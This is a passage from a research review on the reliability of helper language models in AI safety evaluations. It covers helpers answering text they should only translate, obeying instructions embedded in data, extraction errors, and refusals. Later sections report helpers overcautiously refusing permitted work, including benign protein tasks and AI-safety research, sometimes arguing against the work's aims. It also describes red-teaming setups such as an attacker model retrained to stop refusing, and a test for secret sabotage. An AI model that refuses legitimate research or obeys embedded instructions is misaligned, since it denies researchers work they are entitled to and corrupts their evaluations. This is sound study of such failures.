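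Translation had the highest average score of the four tasks, at 52.6%, even though translated outputs had to pass an extra check on their language. Style transfer had the lowest, at 30.1%, but the helper may not have answered the text in all of the failed cases. One of the four styles was "emotional and dramatic", and a helper that rewrites a mathematics problem in that style will probably add details. The judge fails any mathematics output that contains extra information.

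### Prompt remedies and input length

Hwang and colleagues tested three prompt changes with Llama 3.1 70B on the translation task. In the first, they told the model to handle any question or instruction in the input as text and not solve it. In the second, they asked it to think step by step, and in the third, they put the instruction after the input. The table shows the percentage of outputs that passed.

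| Prompt | Story questions | Bias questions | Reasoning | Code requests | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 44 | 70 | 82 | 92 |
| Handle questions as text | 13 | 44 | 75 | 82 | 96 |
| Think step by step | 2 | 40 | 72 | 83 | 96 |
| Instruction last | 8 | 44 | 67 | 8 | 72 |

Telling the model to handle questions as text did no harm on any input, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the paper gives two baselines for story questions with the same model and task. The baseline is 0% in this comparison and 9% in the main results. The gain is 13 points over the first but only 4 over the second, and a 4-point gain could easily be chance with 100 items. Putting the instruction last cut the pass rate for code requests from 82% to 8%.

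Longer inputs made the problem worse. When translating story questions, GPT-4o passed 31% of the time with inputs averaging 362 tokens and 2% with inputs averaging 3,007. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 28% to 5%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the instruction has less influence the further it is from the question at the end of the input. Distance is unlikely to be the only cause, since Llama still passed only 8% of the story items when the instruction came last, right next to the question.

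Helpers can do far better on short questions. *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024) included a baseline of questions to translate with no attack in them. The general-purpose models received four worked examples in the prompt. A judge model classified 92% of their outputs as translations and 6% as answers.

The 6% figure is probably too high, because the same judge classed 7% of the outputs from commercial online translators as answers. Virtually all of those outputs ended with a question mark, as a translated question should, and so did 98% of the general-purpose models' outputs. The worked examples or the short inputs could explain the low rate of answering, but the study didn't vary the examples and input length separately.

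*Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024) gives some reason to think examples matter. It found that larger models translated questions worse than smaller ones in some model families and in settings without examples. However, it tested both plain questions and questions with an added instruction to answer.

### Why helpers answer

Helper models probably answer text they should process because of the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Developers train the model on many requests paired with good responses, so it learns to follow a question with an answer, and it may do so even when it was only asked to translate the question. DIM-Bench did not vary the models' training, so its results can't confirm this explanation, but evidence from other studies fits it.

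Models without this training fail differently. In *The Turking Test*, Efrat and Levy (2020) gave written instructions to GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only to continue text. They adapted several tasks from the instructions given to paid online workers who built language datasets. When asked to write questions, GPT-2 followed the instructions in 4.2% of attempts for a news story and 0.2% for a Wikipedia paragraph. When asked to copy a particular word from a sentence, such as the fourth, it was right 2% of the time.

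When GPT-2 made errors, it often continued the text in its prompt instead of doing the task. Efrat and Levy asked it to write questions about a list of news highlights, and 24% of the outputs they sampled continued the input text, for example with more highlights. In a task based on photo captions, 19% of the sampled outputs continued the instructions.

In a more recent experiment, Nguyen (*VWEN*, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, to paraphrase Vietnamese sentences, and compared several training sets. One set contained almost no questions, and the model trained on it often turned questions into statements. Nguyen also found outputs that answered a question instead of rephrasing it. An automatic check, in which another model tested whether the input and output implied each other, accepted such answers as paraphrases.

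Training on a single task led to the opposite mistake, rewriting text that the model should answer. Nguyen trained some versions of the model only to paraphrase and then asked them whether two sentences meant the same thing. These versions often rewrote the question instead of replying "yes" or "no", and 71% to 74% of their outputs were unusable, compared with none of the original model's. A helper therefore seems to do whatever its training rewarded most often, whether that is answering or rewriting.

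Model design adds to the problem. According to *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), a standard language model starts from the same internal representation of a word whether the word belongs to an instruction or to the data. The model has to infer the word's role from context, including labels such as "Input:", and can still get it wrong.

### When the text contains a competing instruction

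DIM-Bench gives the model one instruction and a text that resembles another instruction. A text can also contain an explicit order that conflicts with the researcher's. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 3,538 examples, many of which contain such conflicts. Under its rule, a model should obey the system message (the developer's standing instructions) over the user's message, and the user's message over earlier conversation or text returned by a tool.

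In one task, the system message tells the model to extract the verbs from the user's message. The user's message contains a passage and an instruction to translate it into Spanish. The correct output is a list of the verbs in the whole message, including those in the translation instruction. A program compares the output with a known list, so the score doesn't depend on a judge model.

The table compares scores out of 100 with and without a conflict. In the tests without a conflict, all the instructions appear in a single user message.

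| Model | All tasks, no conflict | All tasks, conflict | Verb extraction, no conflict | Verb extraction, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 77.2 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 47.8 | 74.9 | 53.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 44.3 | 90.5 | 47.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 30.7 | 84.9 | 2.3 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 29.4 | 85.2 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 14.0 | 89.1 | 0 |

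A model's normal score is a poor guide to how it handles conflicting instructions. Llama 3.1 70B has the best average when there is no conflict and the worst when there is. GPT-4o does much better than GPT-4o mini here, but worse in DIM-Bench. Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o benefits from OpenAI's training on which instructions take priority. If so, that training may help the model resist a direct order in the data but not stop it from answering an ordinary question there.

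In 61% of the errors on the language tasks, which include verb extraction, the model followed only the embedded instruction. These errors are easy to spot because the researcher gets, for example, a Spanish passage instead of a list of verbs. In another 10%, the model mixed the two instructions, for example by listing the verbs in Spanish. In 18%, the embedded instruction distracted the model. It might list the verbs correctly except for those in the instruction itself, and that output would pass most format checks.

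Prompting had mixed results. When Zhang and colleagues added a statement of the priority order to the system message, Llama 3.1 70B's score on the language tasks rose from 7.1 to 13.8, but GPT-4o's fell from 71.7 to 65.7. Stricter wording in the system message, such as telling the model to output nothing else, raised the average verb-extraction score from 31.8 to 37.1 when the embedded instruction was mild. Making only the embedded instruction stricter lowered the score from 31.8 to 9.3.

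Real documents often contain accidental instructions, such as an editor's note to revise a paragraph. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models obey such instructions. Each text in their benchmark, DistractionIF, contains three stray notes. The model has to translate, polish, extract from or otherwise process the text, and it passes only if it completes the task, obeys none of the notes and keeps the right format.

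In the Qwen3 family, larger models did worse. Without step-by-step reasoning, the pass rate fell from 66% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 38% for the 235-billion-parameter one. Turning reasoning on lowered the scores of the standard models with up to about 32 billion parameters, but raised those of three mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. Proprietary models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, generally did better, but none resisted the notes completely.

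To explain the trend, Su and colleagues measured how surprising correct outputs and wrong outputs that obeyed the notes were to each model. The wrong outputs were 2.24 times as surprising as the correct ones to the smallest model, but only 1.30 times as surprising to the 32-billion-parameter model. They conclude that larger models are more likely to treat stray notes as instructions. But all the wrong outputs came from the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so they might be less surprising to larger models in the same family simply because those models write more like it.

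### Newer models and training that separates instructions from data

No one appears to have published a rerun of DIM-Bench on models from 2025 or 2026. Recent studies that use helpers to reword questions give only indirect evidence. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), the researchers told Gemini 3.8 Flash to reword 285 prompts without answering them. Each prompt asked a model to choose between two actions. Two judge models checked the rewrites, and the researchers discarded 23 (8%) that failed at least one check. The study doesn't break down the reasons. If the judges caught every answer, the helper answered at most 8% of the prompts, far fewer than most DIM-Bench results would suggest, though the prompts and checks were different.

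*From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluates models for use by Dutch public authorities, also told its helper not to answer the last question when translating multiple-choice and other test questions. This precaution is easy to add, but the DIM-Bench results suggest that researchers still need to check the output.

Researchers who can retrain a helper have stronger options. Su and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 2,000 texts with stray notes, rewarding it for each requirement it met. Its pass rate rose from 54% to 66% when the instruction and text arrived in one message, and from 60% to 75.5% when the instruction was in the system message. Its scores on general tests of instruction-following did not fall. The same process generated the training and test items, so the gain could be smaller on other kinds of text.

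Zverev and colleagues changed how the model represents data. A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers. Their method, ASIDE, groups the numbers for every data token into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The same word is then represented differently in an instruction than in the data. They fine-tuned models with this change on ordinary instructions so that the models could learn to use the difference.

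The ASIDE paper tests its method by placing an unrelated instruction either in the part of the prompt that the model should obey or in the part it should process. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction only when it appears in the part to obey. ASIDE raised scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, depending on the model, over comparison models that already had special markers around the data and a prompt explaining which part was which. The method requires access to the model's weights and advance information about which tokens are data. A helper pipeline usually has this information because the researcher supplies the instruction and the text separately.

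### What changes with safety material

These editing and translation tests use inputs that give a helper little reason to refuse. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o mini refused to paraphrase only 31 of 53,966 ordinary benchmark questions, or about 0.06%, typically because of explicit language. Harmful requests give a helper more reason to refuse. It may process such a request, answer it or refuse the whole task, and a refusal may replace an answer it would otherwise have given.

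Suppose a helper answers 30 of every 100 harmless requests that it should translate. Given 100 harmful requests, it refuses 60 and answers 12 of the other 40. The number of answers falls from 30 to 12, but they still make up 30% of the items that reach the target model. A real helper might also answer a smaller share of the harmful requests it accepts, because its safety training discourages such answers. The DIM-Bench results can't show which of these effects is larger.

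Running DIM-Bench unchanged on harmful requests wouldn't distinguish refusals from answers, because both fail the judge's checks. Researchers would have to count the two separately. They would also have to retest the prompt remedies, since an instruction to treat a request as text might reduce refusals, answers or both.

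## Tests of helpers that extract answers and facts

An extractor has to return one part of a text and ignore the rest. Much of the evidence on how well models do this comes from exam questions, where the part to extract is the final answer. In one question from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, Eliza earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours of a week and 1.2 times as much for overtime. The right answer for her pay in a 45-hour week is $460.

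To extract an answer, the researcher first defines the field, for example as the total that the reply gives for Eliza's earnings, whether or not it is correct. The extractor then finds the span, which is the exact text that holds the answer, such as "$460.00". Normalisation turns the span into a standard form, here "460", so that a script can compare it with other answers. If the reply explains overtime pay but never gives a total, the extractor returns "none".

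The definition has to cover awkward cases. In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained small models to extract exam answers and wrote rules for several such cases. If a reply gives one number and then replaces it with another, the second number is the answer. If a reply names option B but quotes the text of option C, the correct output is "[No valid answer]". A reply that only repeats the options gets the same label. For example, one model answered a question about where to get a grape with "winery / fruit stand / field / kitchen / food".

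### Fixed patterns and model extractors

The traditional extractor is a regular expression, a pattern of characters for a program to look for. It costs almost nothing to run, always gives the same result for the same text, and can't refuse the task or reply to the text instead of extracting from it. But it finds only the formats its writer anticipated. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested a strict pattern that looked for "The final answer is" followed immediately by digits. Such a pattern finds nothing in "The final answer is $460" because of the dollar sign, and it extracts only the 1 from "1,200".

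Tam and colleagues scored six models' GSM8K replies with this pattern, then again with Claude 3 Haiku extracting the answers. The table shows the percentage of questions each model appeared to get right.

| Target model | Strict pattern | Model extractor | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25.8 | 69.3 | 43.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.4 | 52.4 | 42.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.7 | 75.5 | 31.8 |
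| Claude 3 Haiku | 67.4 | 85.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.9 | 55.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.5 | 86.0 | 3.5 |

If the model extractor is right, more than half of GPT-3.5 Turbo's apparent errors were correct answers that the pattern missed. GPT-3.5 Turbo would then be almost 20 points ahead of Llama 3 8B, although the pattern puts it behind. The evidence for the extractor is good but partly indirect. People agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's extractions on 293 of 300 replies, including all 100 from GSM8K. Tam and colleagues compared the cheaper Claude 3 Haiku with GPT-4 Turbo, not with people, and found a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.86.

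*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a European language model, compares the pattern's scores with human labels. A person checked 1,200 replies, 100 from each of three models on each of four tests. On GSM8K, the pattern gave Llama 3.3 70B a score of 57% and Gemma 3 27B a score of 82%, while the human labels gave them 92% and 93%. The pattern scored Gemma much higher than Llama because Gemma followed the requested format more closely. In all 12 comparisons, the pattern's score was at or below the human score, so its errors didn't cancel out.

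As an alternative to patterns, the report used a panel of three judge models, whose average score was within two points of the human score every time. The judges were given the correct answer and decided whether the reply matched it. This is easier than extracting an answer, and it can't be done when a study has no answer key.

A model can lose points because the pattern finds no answer or because a script fails to recognise the extracted answer as correct. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured these losses separately for 36 models on 15 tests, after asking each model to end with "Final answer:" and its answer. Llama 3 70B lost 30.4 points on open-ended maths, 29.0 of them because the pattern found no answer. Qwen3 32B lost 23.8 points on multiple-choice questions, with 0.5 due to missing answers and the rest to the comparison with the answer key.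 It fell about 18 places in the ranking as a result. Gemma 3 models followed the format almost perfectly when answering questions about a passage, yet lost 12 to 31 points, often because their answers were too wordy to match.

These losses are measured against labels from another model, Nemotron Super. People agreed with those labels in 97.5% of 3,212 annotations, so errors in the labels can't account for losses of 20 or 30 points.

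Researchers could avoid some extraction errors by forcing the target to reply in JSON, but that can change the behaviour they want to measure. When Tam and colleagues required a fixed JSON layout, GPT-3.5 Turbo's GSM8K score fell from about 76% to 49%, although only 0.13% of its JSON replies were unreadable. The later GPT-4o mini, using a feature that guarantees the layout, lost only about three points. Letting the target reply freely and extracting the answer afterwards avoids this effect, but it requires a reliable extractor.

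### Small models trained to extract

Evaluation packages use such different patterns to extract answers that the choice of package can determine the result. Yu and colleagues scored Llama 3 8B on GSM8K with the patterns from three packages and got 80.3%, 77.0% and 2.2%.

To replace such patterns, they trained 19 models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 26,900 replies labelled with the correct extraction. They tested these models on 4,482 replies to questions from 11 datasets absent from the training data. Two people labelled each test reply. The table shows the percentage of correct extractions for GPT-4, two of the packages and two of the trained models.

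| Extractor | Letter options | Short text | Category labels | Maths | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCompass patterns | 77.5 | – | – | 68.1 | 74.4 |
| LM Eval Harness patterns | 65.9 | 74.8 | 83.8 | 20.9 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4 | 65.8 | 80.5 | 67.1 | 67.0 | 69.6 |
| xFinder, 0.5B | 94.8 | 93.4 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 93.4 |
| xFinder, 8B | 95.5 | 94.3 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.2 |

GPT-4's score is surprisingly low, given that people agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on almost 98% of replies in Tam and colleagues' check. Yu and colleagues' definition of a correct extraction probably explains much of the difference. The extractor had to return an option exactly as listed and follow their rules for invalid answers. The trained models had seen thousands of examples of those rules, while GPT-4 had only a prompt. The 24-point gap between GPT-4 and the smallest trained model therefore reflects familiarity with one project's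 rules as well as skill at extraction. Training a model to learn such rules is useful for a researcher with a stable definition and a large dataset.

Size mattered much less than training. The weakest of the 19 trained models had 1.8 billion parameters and scored 90.7%, below the model with 0.5 billion. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found a similar pattern when models judged whether an answer matched the answer key. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, an untrained Qwen3 0.6B was right 50% of the time and a trained copy 94%, close to the 99% of an untrained model more than 20 times larger. Small extractors also cost less to run. Processing 800 replies cost about two cents with the 0.5-billion-parameter xFinder model, compared with about $5 with GPT-4.

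A script can score a reply correctly even when it extracts the wrong answer. In one example from Yu and colleagues, a reply rejected option A and chose D, while the correct answer was C. The OpenCompass pattern extracted "A", and the script still correctly marked the reply wrong because neither A nor D was the right answer. Because of such coincidences, OpenCompass scored 89% of replies correctly while extracting only 74% of answers correctly. Some of these extraction errors are harmless if a study uses only the scores, but not if it passes the extracted text to another helper.

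### Patterns first, then a model

A common compromise is to try patterns first and use a model for the difficult replies. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) did this in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, which compares ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the same companies' models accessed through an API, the channel that programmers use. For multiple-choice and numerical questions, they searched for the answer with a series of patterns and used GPT-4o mini as a backup. The whole pipeline extracted an answer from 99.9% of replies. The researchers checked 1,280 items by hand and agreed with the result for 98.7% of them.

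A backup model that runs only when patterns find no answer can't correct an answer they extracted wrongly. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured this limit by using their trained judge as such a backup. The combination closed between 14% and 39% of the accuracy gap between patterns alone and the judge alone, depending on the type of question. Wang and colleagues' patterns seem to have done better, since a manual check found few wrong extractions. The check concentrated on items marked incorrect, where wrong extractions would mostly turn up.

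The check is less informative about replies that contain no answer. The pipeline has a category for non-extractable items, but the paper's description of scoring doesn't specify whether GPT-4o mini could choose that category itself. A helper without that option has to give an answer even when the reply contains none, and a capable one may answer the question itself.

Suppose 6% of the chatbots' replies and 1% of the API replies contain no answer, and the helper works out the right option in 80% of these cases. This would add 4.8 points to the chatbots' score and 0.8 to the API's, narrowing the gap between them by 4 points. Wang and colleagues measured an average gap of 3.4 points. A manual check of items marked incorrect would miss 80% of these invented answers, because the script would have marked them correct.

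### Filling an empty slot

A helper can also fail by returning something when the text contains nothing to extract. Good results on texts that contain the target element don't rule out this failure. Like a judge's false alarms, it does the most damage when the element is rare.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 transcripts, 50 contain the element to be extracted, such as a threat by the simulated user. The extractor finds 90% of the real cases and invents one in 5% of the other transcripts. On average, it returns 45 true items and 47.5 false ones, so its precision is 49%. The apparent rate of threats is 9.25%, almost twice the true rate of 5%. The table shows how precision changes with the number of transcripts that contain the element.

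| Transcripts with the element, out of 1,000 | True items returned | Invented items returned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 50 | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 49.75 | 8% |

Researchers who knew the extractor's sensitivity and specificity could correct the rate to 5%, but they would still not know which items are genuine. If researchers then send the extracted threats to a target model, about half of the test set will be threats that the extractor invented.

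The problem is hard to see from overall accuracy. In the example with 50 real cases, the extractor handles 94.75% of transcripts correctly, but a useless extractor that always returned "none" would score 95%. To reach 90% precision with the same sensitivity, the extractor could invent an item in at most about 0.5% of the empty transcripts. A test on 100 empty transcripts couldn't confirm a rate that low, because even zero errors would be consistent with a true rate of about 3%.

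The xFinder results don't give a separate false-extraction rate. Yu and colleagues included replies with no valid answer, but their accuracy figures combine missed, wrong and invented answers. Small and large models could therefore have different false-extraction rates despite their similar total accuracy. Training on replies labelled "[No valid answer]" should help a small extractor learn when to return nothing, though the totals don't measure how well it worked.

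### Facts from documents

Facts are harder to extract from documents than from exam replies because documents contain many facts, some fields have no value, and the number of items isn't known in advance. *RegExtract* (Circi, Lionti and colleagues, 2026) tested models on extracting regulations on PFAS, a large class of long-lasting industrial chemicals, from 20 US state documents. Two experts labelled 488 fields, such as the products covered and the exemptions. Each field has a value and a supporting passage from the document, and the model has to write "not specified" when no such passage exists.

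Using a single prompt for everything, GPT-4o identified the regulations with an F1 of 0.88 and scored 0.71 out of 1 on the values inside them. Asking for the values and the supporting passages in separate steps raised the F1 to 0.94 but lowered the value score to 0.67. Adding worked examples for each field gave the best value score, 0.74.

An F1 score doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. An F1 of 0.88 could come from a model that finds every regulation but invents 21% of those it returns, or from one that invents nothing but misses 21%. In the transcript study, invented regulations would contaminate the test set, while missed ones would only make it smaller.

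The scoring rules could also hide errors. A program goes through the real regulations in order and pairs each with the most similar one remaining in the model's output. The paper describes no minimum similarity for a pair. Without one, the program could pair an invented regulation with a real one that the model missed, and F1 would count neither error. The poor match should lower the value score instead, but an invented regulation left unpaired doesn't affect that score.

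Circi and colleagues also excluded documents with unusable output from the averages. One prompt, which asked for the regulations separately from the document's title, date and other general details, gave usable output for only 16 of the 20 documents. Its value score was 0.71, the same as the single prompt's, but counting the four failures as zero would lower it to about 0.57. Every document contained at least one regulation, so the benchmark tests empty fields but not documents with no regulations.

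### Copying errors and silent correction

An extractor can also find the right place and return the wrong words. It may change a digit, drop a "not" or leave out a qualification. Another error is silent correction, in which the extractor returns what the text should have contained. Suppose a target model works out that Eliza earns $400 plus $60, then mistakenly gives her total as $450. The correct extraction is 450. An extractor that returns 460 has removed the target's mistake from the data.

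An extractor can also correct a factual error that it should have copied. If the target agrees with a student that Einstein failed maths and the extractor returns "Einstein did well in maths", the sycophantic reply is scored as accurate. These errors favour the target, and a check limited to items marked as failures won't find them.

A verbatim-match check is easy to run and catches many invented extractions. The researcher asks the helper to copy the span exactly, and a script searches for that string in the source. The researcher normalises the value afterwards, preferably in code, because a helper that returns only "460" may have converted "$460.00" or done the sum itself. In the transcript example, if 38 of the 47.5 invented threats don't appear in the source, rejecting them raises precision from 49% to 83%.

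The script should search only the part of the transcript that the extractor was supposed to read. Otherwise, the student's sentence about Einstein would be accepted as the target's. The script also has to process the extracted text and the transcript in the same way, since curly quotation marks or formatting symbols can make a faithful copy look invented. Wang and colleagues removed such formatting from the chatbot replies before extraction.

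Extracted text can match the source exactly and still be the wrong span. For example, OpenCompass extracted "A" from a reply that rejected option A. Circi and colleagues found a related problem with separate prompts for regulations, which gave equally good values but worse supporting passages. They suggest that the model may sometimes have found the right value in the wrong place by luck. Exact matching also can't detect omissions, because an omission leaves no extracted text to search for.

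Scoring by word overlap is more lenient than exact matching. RegExtract compares each supporting passage with the experts' version using ROUGE, a measure of shared word sequences. If a model copied a 12-word sentence but dropped the word "not", its score would still be about 0.96. Overlap scoring is useful when people could reasonably disagree about where a passage begins and ends, but detecting a reversed meaning requires a separate check.

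### From exam answers to adversarial text

None of these tests measured how well an extractor finds the harmful request in an adversarial prompt. The results for patterns probably apply to that task too, though patterns may do worse there. They failed even when the target was told to write a set phrase before its answer, and a request inside a story or a long conversation has no such phrase. Patterns remain the better choice for text that researchers assembled themselves with fixed markers between the parts, since the program only has to find the markers.

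The high accuracy of model extractors is less likely to carry over to adversarial prompts. A multiple-choice reply has one answer from a short list, and a script can reject anything outside that list. An adversarial prompt may contain several requests, or spread one request over several sentences, and two careful people may mark different spans. Seeing the exam question also helps an extractor. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues removed the question from their judge's input, accuracy on passage-based answers fell from 89% to 84%, although it hardly changed for maths. An adversarial prompt comes with no exam question, so the extractor has to rely on the researcher's definition of the field.

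RegExtract is a closer comparison because its models had to find an unknown number of items in long texts and copy the supporting words. But its documents were written to inform readers, while an adversarial prompt may disguise its purpose and include instructions that the helper could follow by mistake. Safety training might also lead a helper to return a milder request than the one in the text. Checking that the returned words appear verbatim in the text would expose that change, but would not expose a helper that returned "none" because its training discouraged it from repeating the request. Researchers can detect those cases only by including prompts in which people have already marked the request.

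## Records of helpers that refuse safety work

When a helper refuses to write test messages, the target can look safer than it is. In preliminary runs for *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a small pilot of adversarial conversations, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write the adversarial messages. Owiredu-Ashley then trained a replacement attacker from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Owiredu-Ashley claims that this model "eliminates" refusals, but it still refused three times in the main experiment.

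That experiment ran 15 conversations, one for each combination of five harmful goals and three targets (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2). Each conversation lasted up to ten rounds and stopped early if the target complied. If the attacker refused, the target received nothing in that round. All three of the attacker's refusals came in conversations with Gemini, which complied in one of its five. Claude complied in two and GPT-5.2 in one.

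The lost rounds may have made Gemini look more resistant, but by less than the paper implies. The paper says Gemini lost three of "10 possible attack turns", which doesn't fit five conversations of up to ten rounds each. Its averages give 41 rounds with Gemini, so the refusals removed 7% of the rounds, not 30%. Gemini still received 38 messages, compared with 32 for Claude, because two of Claude's conversations ended in the first round. At worst, the missing messages would have succeeded in both affected conversations, and Gemini would have complied in three of five. All four actual successes came within the first two rounds, so a message lost later in a conversation probably made no difference.

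The evidence for the 85% figure is weaker. The paper doesn't give the number of requests, their wording or the version of GPT-4. It also gives no refusal rate for Llama before the extra training, so readers can't tell how many refusals the training prevented.

Owiredu-Ashley suggests that Gemini's own refusals, which the attacker read as part of the conversation, may have triggered the attacker's remaining safety training. Three refusals are too few to test that idea. If it is right, the most cautious targets would face the fewest tests, which would bias comparisons in their favour.

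### Refusals of biological research prompts

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals on a much larger scale. They gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design and collected five replies to each. The prompts came in groups of three, with the same task applied to different proteins. The benign version used a human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous microbe, and the dual-use version a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. A panel of three judge models classified the replies.

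A separate set of 15 prompts had openly harmful aims, so a well-trained model should refuse them all. The table shows the percentage of replies that Weidener and colleagues counted as refusals for ten of the models. Each percentage is based on 235 replies in the first three columns and 75 in the last.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 97.0 | 95.3 | 100 |
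| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 96.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 91.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3 | 91.5 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 87.7 | 100 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 54.0 | 81.7 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3 | 15.7 | 42.1 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 2.6 | 17.0 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

A helper with a lower overall refusal rate can still skew a dataset more. Suppose a study plans equal numbers of benign, borderline and dual-use items, and its generator refuses at the rates in the table. Grok would deliver 54% of the items, but only 11% of those would be dual-use instead of the planned third. Kimi would deliver 5% of the items, of which 29% would be dual-use. Researchers would notice at once that Kimi was almost useless as a generator, but they would notice the skew in Grok's output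 only if they checked the mix of items.

Refusals also depended on the kind of task, even when the subject stayed the same. For benign human proteins, the four Claude models in the study refused 10% of requests to predict a structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. For borderline proteins, they refused 35% of requests to write data-analysis scripts and every request for the other seven kinds of task. The prompts asked for scientific help, not test items, so models asked to generate test items could refuse at different rates.

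Weidener and colleagues then varied the system prompt for five of the models and tested them on 36 of the prompts. An instruction to refuse when in doubt raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0.6% to 86.7% and Mistral Large 3's from 0.6% to 35.6%. A system prompt written to make a chatbot cautious could therefore make a model refuse too often to be usable as a helper.

Describing the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work did not reduce refusals. Nova Pro and Mistral already refused almost nothing, so their rates had almost no room to fall. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on benign prompts rose from 41.7% to 61.7%. The paper says the confidence intervals for these two rates don't overlap, but the intervals in its table do (30.1–54.3% and 49.0–72.9%). The 60 replies behind each rate also come from only 12 prompts, so the increase is uncertain. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 always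 refused borderline and dual-use prompts, regardless of the system prompt.

An error by one of the three helper models used as judges nearly changed the result of this test. The model labelled 58% of the replies it assessed "non-responsive", although many were long technical answers. When Weidener and colleagues counted that label as a refusal, DeepSeek R1 without a system prompt appeared to refuse 93.3% of prompts. The rate fell to 15.0% when they excluded the label.

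### Refusals to study or change other models

Safety researchers also ask models to help study or modify other AI systems. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested for the UK government's AI Security Institute whether four models would secretly sabotage such work. In simulated scenarios, each model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company. The researchers found no clear sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused openly. The older Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 hardly ever did.

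Each scenario combined a research aim with an activity, such as generating training data or summarising experimental results. Some aims concerned safety, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, and others were ordinary, such as improving its maths. The two models with high refusal rates refused mainly because of the aim. The overall refusal rate did not depend on whether the research would change the assistant itself or a different model.

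When the models refused, they sometimes objected to the aim of the work, for example by arguing that a model should be able to report wrongdoing. They also wrote that an AI system shouldn't take part in its own training without human approval, or that a task was too broad to carry out without oversight. Sometimes they offered recommendations instead of doing the work.

Souly and colleagues publish the refusal rates only as charts and don't give the number of scenarios, so their results are better evidence for the pattern than for its size. Counting was also complicated because the helper that ran each scenario could return to an earlier point after a refusal and try again. One scenario could therefore contain both refusals and successful attempts, and its result depends on whether researchers count the last attempt, any attempt or the average.

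Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, also found that whether models helped depended on the aim of the request. They asked five models to build experiments that might harm other models, if models can be harmed at all. One request was to train a model so that its reports about its own welfare would be unreliable. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 98% of the time and weakened the request in the other 2%. Kimi K3 refused 28% of the time. GPT-5.5 built what the user asked for in 98% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 always did.

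In contrast, the models almost never refused to build a test of emotional instability, in which a model faces an impossible coding task and a judge scores its replies for distress. Cassel and colleagues varied one sentence in the request, which either gave no purpose or said that the user worked on AI safety or on AI welfare. Refusals stayed near zero in every version.

This is consistent with the AI Security Institute's results. Souly and colleagues varied what the research would do to a model, while Cassel and colleagues varied the user's reason for wanting the same experiment. Refusal rates changed only when the research changed. But refusals in the Cassel study were already near zero, so it couldn't show whether a good reason would reduce them.

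A helper may also respond differently depending on the target model. Cassel and colleagues asked Claude to build experiments on 66 open models of different sizes. The larger the model named in the request, the more often Claude refused or added protections for it. A study that uses Claude to build the same test for several targets could therefore get different tests. Leaving the target's name out of the request would avoid this.

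### Model size and company policy

Helpers are often small or old models. RefusalBench includes two pairs of models from the same company and generation, and in neither pair did the smaller model refuse more. The comparison is rough because companies rarely publish model sizes, so the smaller product has to stand in for the smaller model. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite refused 1.1% of the 141 prompts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 refused almost equally often, at 74.6% and 75.0%. GPT-5.4 Mini refused far less than GPT-5.5, but those models belong to different generations.

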